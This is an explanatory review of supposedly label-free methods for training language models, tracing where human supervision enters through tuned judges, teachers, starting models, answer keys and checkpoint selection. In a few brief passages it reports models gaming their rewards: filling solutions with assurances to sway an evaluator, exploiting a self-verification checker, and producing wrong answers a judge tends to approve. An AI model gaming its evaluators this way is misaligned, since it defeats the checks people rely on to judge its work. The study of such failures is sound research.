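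Most of the other evaluators they tried were also base models. The exception may be SmolLM3-3B, since it is unclear from the name whether they used a base or a tuned version. Even a base model can inherit human preferences through its pretraining text. Qwen2.5's developers, for example, filtered some of their pretraining text with reward models. Still, this method has no tuned judge that could explain its success.

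Training on an evaluator's verdicts needs human help to stay accurate. In long runs the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and solutions filled up with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented it, but that adds indirect supervision.

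The paper's experiment outside mathematics depends on labels even more. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to rely on the passage it was given. The model scored 70.4% on a test of faithfulness, compared with 61.8% for training on answer matching alone. Their description of this improvement as "without labels" is inaccurate, because the training reward still included answer matching and one of the three questions put to the evaluator contained the correct answer. The experiment does show that the extra questions helped a supervised method, which is a useful result.

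### Cross-Model Entropy

The reward in Cross-Model Entropy depends entirely on the verifier, but Gorbett and Shirazi are inconsistent about which model they used. They name gemma-3n-E4B-it in the main experiments, gemma-4-E4B-it in the comparison of verifiers, and gemma-3-1b-it in the appendix. The "it" suffix means all three are instruction-tuned, so any of them could have passed on human preferences.

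The mathematics explains how. If p is the distribution of responses from the model in training and q is the verifier's, then for the version of the method that scores whole responses,

expected reward = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ q).

Here H(p) is the entropy of the model's responses, and KL(p ‖ q) measures how far p is from q and is zero when they are identical. Raising the reward therefore moves the model towards the verifier, especially towards the responses to which the verifier assigns the highest probability. Gorbett and Shirazi recognise that this is close to distillation. They argue that a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the drift, but their appendix sets the penalty's weight to zero.

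Gorbett and Shirazi took their training prompts from UltraFeedback and write that they discarded its "human preference annotations". According to the Zephyr paper, those annotations came from GPT-4. Discarding them kept GPT-4's judgments out of the training, but the mislabeling shows how easily people lose track of where labels came from.

Gorbett and Shirazi also ran a rare comparison of untuned and tuned models as judges. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with eight different verifiers and had two commercial chatbots compare the trained models with the untrained one. A score of 50% would mean no improvement. Training with a random-weight verifier led to a score of 55.8%, with the untuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to 63.0%, and with the largest Gemma verifier to 70.0%. The best verifier therefore produced a gain of 20 points, compared with 13 for the verifier without instruction tuning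 and almost 6 for random weights. The gap between Gemma and the untuned Qwen could come from Gemma's tuning or from its size, since it is several times larger. Within the Qwen family, a larger, instruction-tuned verifier did no better than the small untuned one. Using the pretrained version of the same Gemma model as the verifier would show how much its tuning matters.

The table lists where each method's labels or scores came from.

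| Method | Source of the labels or scores | Preference tuning in that source? | Other human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (harm labels) | Pretrained model in the main runs | No | Principles, helpfulness comparisons, an RLHF assistant's rewrites |
| Zephyr | GPT-4 | Yes | Dialogues from GPT-3.5, filters for unwanted phrases |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Construction of the pairs, with judgements by Mixtral and Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Yes, in the models that judged | Requests written by people |
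| RLCD | The note used to prompt each answer | No | Paired phrases, dialogues from an earlier project |
| Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation | Qwen3-4B-Base by default | No | Questions and weights, some correct answers |
| Cross-Model Entropy | Instruction-tuned Gemma model | Probably | Prompts |

The wording of a claim doesn't reliably show whether a judge or teacher passes on human preferences. Zephyr reports "no human annotation" and RLCD reports training "without using human feedback", but Zephyr's preferences came from an RLHF model, while RLCD's came from a base model following written notes.

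### Teachers can matter more than judges

Zephyr's recipe, which used answers from GPT-3.5 and preferences from GPT-4, became common. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tested whether the preferences were responsible for the gains.

One study used about 46,000 requests to train each of several base models in two ways. In the usual pipeline, the model first learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests. For each remaining request, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the partly trained model, and the model learned from these choices by direct preference optimisation. In the simpler alternative, the model learned to imitate GPT-4's own answers to all the requests. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers to 805 new requests. This should have favoured the pipeline, because GPT-4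 had also supplied its training preferences.

For most base models, the pipeline improved the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat the pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the pipeline's first step, its feedback added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues found similar results when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher and judge.

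In the appendix, direct preference optimisation on GPT-4's choices added 14.43 points to the partly trained Mistral 7B. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, added at most 3.36, perhaps because of a limited computing budget. The paper puts the advantage of imitating GPT-4 at about 20 points, but it is unclear whether that is measured from the partly trained model or from the PPO result.

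Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from access to GPT-4, and training on its answers provided that benefit at least as well as training on its verdicts. This makes sense, because a verdict between two answers carries at most one bit, while an answer of several hundred words can carry far more. So a paper that names its judge but not the teacher that wrote its training answers may leave out the larger source of supervision. However, the experiment can't show how much of GPT-4's help came from human preferences. GPT-3.5 had also been through RLHF, and GPT-4 may have been the better teacher mainly because of its pretraining.

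### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with that preference. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers also proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a small enough step of imitating the teacher will not move the student away from the teacher, whatever data is used.

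Checking what the text is about therefore can't rule out inherited preferences when a student is trained on text from a closely related teacher. Constitutional AI is a possible case, because a pretrained model learned from rewrites by an assistant from the same line of models, though nobody knows whether the effect played any part there. The effect is much less likely to explain anything Zephyr learned, because Mistral and GPT-4 are unrelated models. The owl experiment also used text written by the teacher, and a judge's list of verdicts can carry far less information about a hidden trait than such text can.

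### When a student surpasses its judge

People who accept a claim of "no human supervision" despite a tuned judge sometimes argue that the student can't merely be copying human preferences secondhand, because it ends up better than the judge. Students can indeed surpass their judges. When Rentschler and Roberts used a frozen Qwen3-4B-Base as the evaluator, the model in training did about as well as with an evaluator that changed along with it, and it solved about three times as many problems as its judge could.

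This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose 30% of a student's answers are right, and a judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Of the approved answers, 46% are right. If the student learns to produce answers like those, and the judge's error rates stay the same, the share of approved answers that are right rises to 63% in the next round and 77% in the one after. Each round doubles the odds of a right answer, although the judge is often wrong. The process fails if the student finds wrong answers that the judge approves especially often, as happened in the long runs.

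The student also has to produce some good answers for the judge to pick out. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a toy problem of 100 possible answers. The student's typical answer ranked around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from preferences over the student's answers, because the student almost never produced a very good one. A student that sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile could have overtaken the teacher.

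A student that surpasses its judge shows that the judge's ability didn't limit the student's, and that some of the skill must have come from the student's own pretraining or practice. For a claim about mathematical ability, that may be the important point, since an answer key can confirm the improvement independently of the judge. But surpassing the judge doesn't show where the student's standard for a good answer came from. If a judge has learned from crowdworkers to favour evasive replies, a very capable student may write more skilful evasions than any crowdworker could, but it will still have learned evasiveness from the crowdworkers.

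## How much of the gain comes from the starting model

Some label-free methods use no judge or teacher. The model answers a problem many times, and the reward is based on its own answers or confidence. Earlier human judgement can influence the result mainly through the starting model, which may also account for much of the result. Researchers disagree about how much of a reported gain comes from the new training.

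### Rewards taken from the model itself

The best-known of these methods is Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which applies the majority-vote reward to unlabelled test problems. Other methods ignore agreement between answers and reward a response for the confidence with which the model wrote it. One of them, Intuitor, uses self-certainty,

r = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ), summed over all n tokens of the response,

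where pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Entropy minimisation uses r = −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ) instead. If there were only two possible tokens, an even split between them would earn 0 for self-certainty and −0.69 for entropy, and a 90–10 split would earn 0.51 and −0.33. Both rewards stay the same whichever of the two tokens is right.

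### Why these rewards sharpen

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. If π₀(y) is the probability that this earlier version writes response y, and π(y) is the probability after training, then training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the size of the penalty. This expression equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where

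π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. KL can't be negative, so the best possible result is π*. In other words, training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by e², or about 7.39, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged before rescaling. If the model gives one answer half the time and another 30% of the time, majority voting rewards only the first.

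| Answer | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Second most common | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| All others | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Majority voting always favours the model's most common answer, so if that answer is correct, accuracy on this problem rises from 50% to 88%. If the second most common answer is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 7%, whereas an answer key would have raised it from 30% to 76%. The formula is the same for both rewards, but an answer key can favour an answer that the model rarely gives.

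In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues prove that repeating this step drives the majority answer's probability toward 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and its probability rises every round. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as answer checks.) The remaining gap is multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is 0.135 in the example. Real training moves more slowly because it takes only a partial step each round. They extend the argument to confidence rewards and conclude that all these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution.

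The theorem treats each problem separately, and experiments on single problems mostly agree with it. He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on only one.

But a change in the weights that sharpens one answer can also affect the model's answers to other problems. In a further experiment, the model was trained separately on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. It still learned to solve two other problems it had been getting wrong.

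Label-free training can do more than make a model give its existing majority answers more often. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a majority vote over 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before TTRL was right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL on the same problems, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only made the model always give its initial majority answers, accuracy would have stopped at about 50.8%.

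### Early gains and later collapse

When He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with the answer key on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They tuned five different rewards, and performance eventually fell under nearly every setting. The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy produced repetition.

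The collapse occurred with 512 or more training problems but not with 32 or 128. In one run, the model improved on two competition benchmarks even though the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of the 32 training problems, so correct majority answers can't explain the improvement.

Some models collapse much sooner than others when trained on majority-vote rewards. He, Zuo and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the point at which fewer than 1% of these rewards agree with those an answer key would give. Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. The researchers recommend the measure as an efficient way to choose a starting model. Calculating it as they define it requires an answer key, although they say it needs no ground truth.

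They contrast these rewards with self-verification, in which a model checks its own work against written rules. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The model exploited the checker for a while during training, but the reward became more accurate again and performance kept improving. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of the two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both. The tuned version's accuracy started above 60%, already higher than the base version's final accuracy, and ended above 80%. Self-verification avoided the collapse but worked better when training started from a model that people had helped to tune.

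### Which starting models benefit

An appendix to the same study compares starting models from different stages of training after further training with majority voting on the same problems. Among the Llama models, the base model failed first, at about step 40, followed by one with extra mathematical training, one tuned on example answers, and finally the full instruction-tuned model. This is the order one would expect if tuning supplied the ability that label-free training needs.

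The Qwen models don't fit that pattern. Self-agreement reached 100% by about step 180 in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model trained on more mathematics, stayed stable, and so did a model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. In this family, mathematical training seems to have mattered more than general instruction tuning, even though the instruction tuning included human preferences. The models differ in too many ways for either pattern to establish what keeps training stable.

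*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) shows with Qwen2.5 base models that model size can also matter a great deal. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Model size | Untrained | TTRL (majority vote) | Intuitor (self-certainty) | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 33.8 |
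| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |

The largest model did almost as well with majority voting as with an answer key, while the smallest lost all its accuracy. The smallest model's early attempts at a problem often included no correct answer, so the majority answer was wrong. An answer key still helped it by rewarding the few correct answers it produced.

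A small starting model isn't always a disadvantage, though. In experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4B version. Roy and colleagues also raised their 0.5B model to 32.8 by starting with easy problems and skipping any problem where no two answers agreed. They sorted the problems by difficulty and had another language model write more of them, so their method uses more outside judgement than plain majority voting.

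Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, tried to make training less dependent on the majority being right. Their method weights every answer according to how often it occurs. It also penalises all responses to a problem when agreement is very low, and gives less weight to problems on which the starting model was inconsistent. After training Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems, they report an average score of 51.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for training with the correct answers and 42.2 for TTRL.

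The overall scores were nearly tied, but the results differed by subject. The answer-key version did better on all four mathematics benchmarks, averaging 49.0 to RESTRAIN's 46.1, and RESTRAIN made up the difference on two sets of science questions. The near-tie also depends on the starting model. Starting from OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8 over the six benchmarks and the answer-key version averaged 39.6. Yu and colleagues name both starting models, so a reader can see that the abstract's phrase "nearly matching gold-label training" fits the Qwen model much better.

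### Gains from fixing the prompt

Some of a reported gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. In the table above, the 1.5B model starts at 3.8%, far below the 0.5B model, although it solves 55% of the easier GSM8K problems before training. It was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. The untrained OctoThinker model in the RESTRAIN experiments also scored unusually low, with 8.6% on MMLU-STEM, where questions have four options and guessing would give about 25%. Training raised this to 65.4%, but much of the increase must have come from learning to answer in a usable format.

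Different research teams can also get very different scores for the same model. Yu and colleagues report 29.8% on MATH-500 for untrained OctoThinker, while *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.6%. The latter paper also reports 72.4% on GSM8K for untrained Qwen3-4B-Base. Rentschler and Roberts had that model rise from about 30% to over 90%, and their prompt may account for more of that gain than the training does.

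Chat templates are a common cause of low starting scores. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's request from the model's reply, and a base model may have seen few of them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official template sharply lowered the scores of its base models. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the performance it already had without the template. They cite *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that leaving out dialogue-style prompts can improve mathematical reasoning. *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers publish their training data as well as their models, confirms that simple prompts work much better than chat templates when training starts from a base model.

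Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the starting model when the starting model is given a standard prompt with a few worked examples. This takes almost no work to check. A label-free method that fails the test may still be useful, but its developers can't claim that it improved the model's reasoning.

### Rewards that carry no information

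A good prompt gives a fairer starting score but doesn't show whether the reward contributed to the gain. Researchers can test this by replacing the reward with one that contains no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each of five rewards, keeping everything else the same. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

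| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing (1 or 0 at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards produced a gain of 27 points without labels, but random rewards produced 21, so at most about six points depend on the votes. A paper that reported only the majority-vote result could claim all 27. Two of Gadetsky and colleagues' uPRM experiments have the same problem because they started from Qwen2.5-Math models, which makes it hard to credit the total gain to the reward.

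Random rewards rarely worked outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues tested eight more models, including Llama models and OLMo2-7B with and without instruction tuning. Both OLMo models changed little when rewarded at random or for wrong answers, and improved clearly only when the rewards were based on the answer key. The researchers also reran TTRL on ten models. It consistently helped the Qwen models but, with a few exceptions, not the others.

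Qwen2.5-Math stood out partly because it often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Training raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, even with random rewards. This increase explains only part of the gain. If every answer had used code and been as accurate as the earlier answers with code, overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

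In the latest version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally until it reaches a limit. Beyond that limit, clipping blocks pushes that would move the probability further away but allows those that bring it back. A token that starts at 0.50 has limits of 0.40 and 0.60, so the effects balance. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies and the token becomes more likely on average. Random rewards can therefore make the model more likely to write what it already tended to write.

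This account is disputed. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the subject, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the bias from clipping was too small to explain the gains, and it reported gains on models other than Qwen. It proposes instead that random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model is more accurate. The question is still open, according to the review, because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

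### Memorised answers

A simpler explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. Wu and colleagues also report signs of memorisation in the Qwen3 models, the family used in the RESTRAIN experiments.

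Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic that couldn't have been in its earlier training data. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. The comparison isn't completely even, because the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses while the random one was always 0 or 1. Still, the findings fit Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen2.5 models came out. On that test, training with the answer key worked clearly better than training with the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, that random and wrong rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

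Memorisation also matters for classifying the supervision. If a model learned a benchmark's solutions during pretraining and majority voting recovers them, those solutions have entered the training run through the weights, even though the training program never read them from the benchmark. For a method that claims to train "without ground truth", this is the first source of supervision to check.

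### Random rewards on open models

Contamination can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model solved 2.5% of them. Training with correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards added 4.3.

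The developers then began mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model started from 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, reaching between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve later checkpoints, the average effect varied widely, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three. A researcher who ran one lucky seed could easily mistake random rewards for a successful method.

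Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on identical responses with identical random rewards to test whether the later one gained more only because it produced better answers to learn from. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. The difference therefore comes partly from the responses and partly from how the model itself reacts to training. In another test, a later mid-training checkpoint received random tokens in place of each question. Its accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and stayed between 14.5% and 23% if it didn't.

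Random rewards did not improve the finished Olmo 3 Base on its developers' benchmarks. The developers used them as a negative control, after removing reinforcement learning problems that overlapped with the pretraining or test data. Real rewards improved the same model considerably on AIME problems. Mao and colleagues report large random-reward gains for Olmo 3 7B late in mid-training, but they used simple generated arithmetic and found large differences between checkpoints, so both results can be right.

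The choice of training problems also matters. In small, controlled experiments, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards on a broad mixture of prompts made the model's outputs more random and badly damaged its abilities. It also found that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Reinforcement learning can therefore go beyond what the starting model can already do, which makes it more important to test how much a given label-free reward adds.

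### What "we start from a base model" leaves open

Researchers often start from a base model to avoid inherited preferences, but its training data may still include some instruction data or laundered labels. The Qwen2.5 base models used for uPRM are one example. OLMo 2's mid-training mixture also included data chosen for particular tasks. Developers commonly call a model "base" even after such training, so readers can learn little from the word about how people selected or checked the data.

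Other models can also enter training after it starts. Wei and colleagues describe DiagEvo, a method in which a base model writes its own problems and learns from its majority answers "without external task resources". But a separate instruction-tuned model compares failed solutions with ones that agree with the majority, identifies the errors, and helps decide which problems come next. With the smallest version of this helper, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 50.0% to 57.4% on average over nine benchmarks. A helper with nearly 60 times as many parameters raised the average only to 58.2%. A method without a tuned helper reached 53.8%, but it differs from DiagEvo in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the helper's tuning contributed. Replacing the helper with its base version would test that directly.

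### Separating human labels from pretraining text

An ability can come from the starting model without having come from human labels. The change in OLMo 2 appeared before any official instruction tuning, and adding instruction tuning to OLMo2-7B didn't make random rewards work in experiments by Shao and colleagues. This counts against the idea that preference labels or example answers explain most of these gains. Ordinary mathematical text may supply the ability. In Qwen2.5, the effects of mathematical text and human labels are hard to separate because some of that text had already passed through reward models.

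A direct test would change the mid-training data of a fully open model and keep everything else fixed. Researchers could take several copies of the model from the end of pretraining and train some on mathematical text that nobody had graded or filtered with a tuned model. The others would get the same amount of text, with part of it replaced by solutions that people, answer keys or reward models had selected. The researchers would then train every copy separately with majority voting, random rewards and an answer key, using many random seeds and newly generated problems.

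Each gain should be measured from the best score that the untrained copy can reach with ordinary prompting. If G₁ is the average gain from majority voting with the selected solutions and G₀ is the average gain without them, then G₁ − G₀ estimates how much the selected solutions contributed. For example, if G₁ is 20 points and G₀ is 18, the selected solutions contributed an estimated 2 points, and the other 18 didn't depend on them. The runs with random rewards would show how much of either gain depended on the votes.

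Adding instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of the same copies would extend the test to those kinds of human judgement. None of this requires pretraining a model from scratch. OLMo 2's response to random rewards changed after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.13% of the number used in pretraining, so a university group with moderate computing power could probably run a small version of the test.

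## Whether answer keys and validation labels count

Researchers who start from a base model and use no outside judge may still depend on human labels that came with their datasets. Mathematics datasets usually include the answers, and benchmarks include labelled test examples. A training program can use these labels as rewards, derive other kinds of labels from them, or filter data with them. Researchers can also use them to choose settings and checkpoints. People disagree about whether an answer key is human supervision, and about which of these uses researchers should mention when they claim that training was label-free.

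### Answers as the reward

A run that rewards responses for matching an answer key plainly trains on the key, but how much the key adds is less obvious. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared majority-vote rewards with the rewards that a key would have given on AIME 2024. At the start of training, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those from the key. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most responses earned 0 under both the vote and the key.

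The 92% figure understates the key's importance. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a problem. Three give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other twelve each give a different wrong answer. Majority voting rewards the three that agree, so 12 of its 16 rewards match the key's. But training on the four mismatched rewards makes the model more likely to give the shared wrong answer and less likely to give the right one.

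### Step labels made from final answers

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to train a process reward model "without human annotations". They estimate each step's label from rollouts, in which a language model, the completer, finishes the partial solution eight times. The soft label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if any attempt reaches it and 0 otherwise.

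In the fraction problem from the first section, the answer is 14. Suppose the completer continues from the correct line 5x = 2(3x − 7) and 6 of its 8 attempts reach 14. The soft label is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Now suppose it continues from the slip 5x = 6x − 7, and one of the 8 attempts corrects the error and reaches 14. The soft label drops to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1. The researchers trained on hard labels because they fit a standard training pipeline, so the slip would have counted as a good step.

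More attempts make this error more common. If each attempt from a bad step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the hard label is wrong 34% of the time with four attempts and 57% of the time with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues marked 160 steps by hand to check their labels. With four attempts by a large completer, 86% of the hard labels were correct, and accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose. They still used eight attempts for the training set, so the hand-marked steps don't seem to have determined the number they chose.

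Nobody marked a step for training, but the program can't compute either label without the known answer, 14. Existing answers can also improve the labels if the completer was trained on them. The labels were noticeably worse when the researchers removed the questions being labelled from the completer's training data. "Without human annotations" is therefore accurate about marks on steps but not about the data as a whole.

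Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid the extra attempts. They score a whole solution y as

r(y) = β · log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives the solution and π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model. In one version of the method, training adjusts π until σ(r) predicts whether the final answer is correct. The logarithm of a solution's probability is a sum over its tokens, so r splits into a separate score for each step. These are called implicit process rewards. Suppose the log-ratios for three steps are 10, −30 and −4. With β = 0.05, the value the researchers used, the step scores are 0.5, −1.5 and −0.2. They add up to −1.2, which gives the solution a 23% chance of being correct, and the second step looks like the culprit.

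The researchers trained on eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems and checked every solution against the true answer. Their title is accurate because it rules out only process labels, and anyone who already has the answers can get the rewards without further labelling. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement, perhaps because those labels also come from final answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticizes the method for fitting only the score of a whole solution during training, when users rely on the scores of its parts.

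*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler rule, labelling every step in a solution right or wrong according to whether the final answer is right. A solution to the fraction problem that ends in x = 7 gets three "wrong" labels, although its first step was fine. To limit the harm, the model can also assign probability to a "buffer" between right and wrong. During training, a random draw determines whether the buffer counts towards the required label, which stops the model from putting all its probability there.

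FreePRM averaged 53.0 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. A Qwen mathematics model of the same size scored 28.9 after training on Math-Shepherd's step labels and 56.5 after training on PRM800K's human step labels. On this test, final answers can provide most of the benefit of human step labels, but the result depends heavily on how researchers turn those answers into step labels.

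| Method | Labels it removes | Labels it keeps | Authors' wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Human marks on steps | Final answers | "without human annotations" |
| Implicit process rewards | Human and automatic marks on steps | Final answers | "without process labels" |
| FreePRM | Human and automatic marks on steps | Final answers | "weakly supervised" |

FreePRM's wording is the most informative of the three, because it makes clear that some supervision remains. Summaries by others can easily lose such details. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly groups methods like these under "weaker or indirect supervision", but describes implicit process rewards as coming from "unlabeled trajectories". Every one of those trajectories had a label for its final answer, though not for its steps.

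### Answers as a filter

In rejection sampling, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program discards those that don't match the answer key, and the model learns to imitate the rest. The model imitates only its own text, so the key is never a training target. But the key alone determines which solutions the model learns from. If two of eight match, it learns only from those two.

This filter is equivalent to an extreme form of reward. The formula in the previous section multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, then as β approaches zero the correct responses end up with all the probability, in their original proportions. Rejection sampling trains the model to imitate that same distribution. So if an answer key counts as supervision when it provides the reward, it should also count when it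 filters the data.

The measured effect of filtering can be small. When Wang, Li and colleagues applied rejection sampling to Mistral-7B, its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 29.9%, compared with 33.0% after reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd. They suspect that the model's earlier training data had been processed similarly. If so, the baseline had already benefited from an answer key, and the 1.3-point gain understates the key's contribution.

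Answers can also determine which problems a model trains on. PRIME, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), uses the same final-answer labels to reward responses, update an implicit process reward model, and drop problems that the model always or never solves. A method without an answer key can instead filter problems by whether the model's sampled answers agree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, leave a problem out of the ordinary update when all the sampled answers are the same. This filter can't distinguish a problem the model always gets right from one it always gets wrong.

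### Labels that choose the result

Labels can matter a great deal even if the training program never reads them. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy (an invented figure), improves, and then collapses, as the label-free runs in the previous section often did. Researchers who use labels to choose a checkpoint can pick one from before the collapse. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information, however many labels they consult.

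| Checkpoint | Start | 4 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 63 | 70 | 64 | 30 | 5 |

Researchers who use labels to pick checkpoint 7 can report a gain of 20 points. Without labels, they might keep the last checkpoint and lose 45 points. They can't rely on the majority-vote reward to detect the collapse, because it can keep rising throughout. They could also decide in advance to stop at checkpoint 7, which uses no labels in this run. But if they chose 7 because an earlier, labelled run peaked there, their choice still depended on labels.

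Picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the reported score even when training has changed nothing. Suppose each of 20 checkpoints has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 test problems, independently. With one answer per problem, the best checkpoint will on average score about 17 percentage points above its true accuracy. Averaging over 32 answers per problem cuts this to about 3 points.

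In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much hidden validation labels help in few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from a handful of labelled examples. Many papers described their methods as few-shot but used much larger labelled sets to choose prompts and settings. Perez and colleagues gave ADAPET, a leading method, 32 examples per task and compared 16 combinations of stopping point and one other setting.

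| How the researchers chose the setting | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Best setting according to the validation labels | 77.2 |
| Average over all 16 settings | 73.9 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
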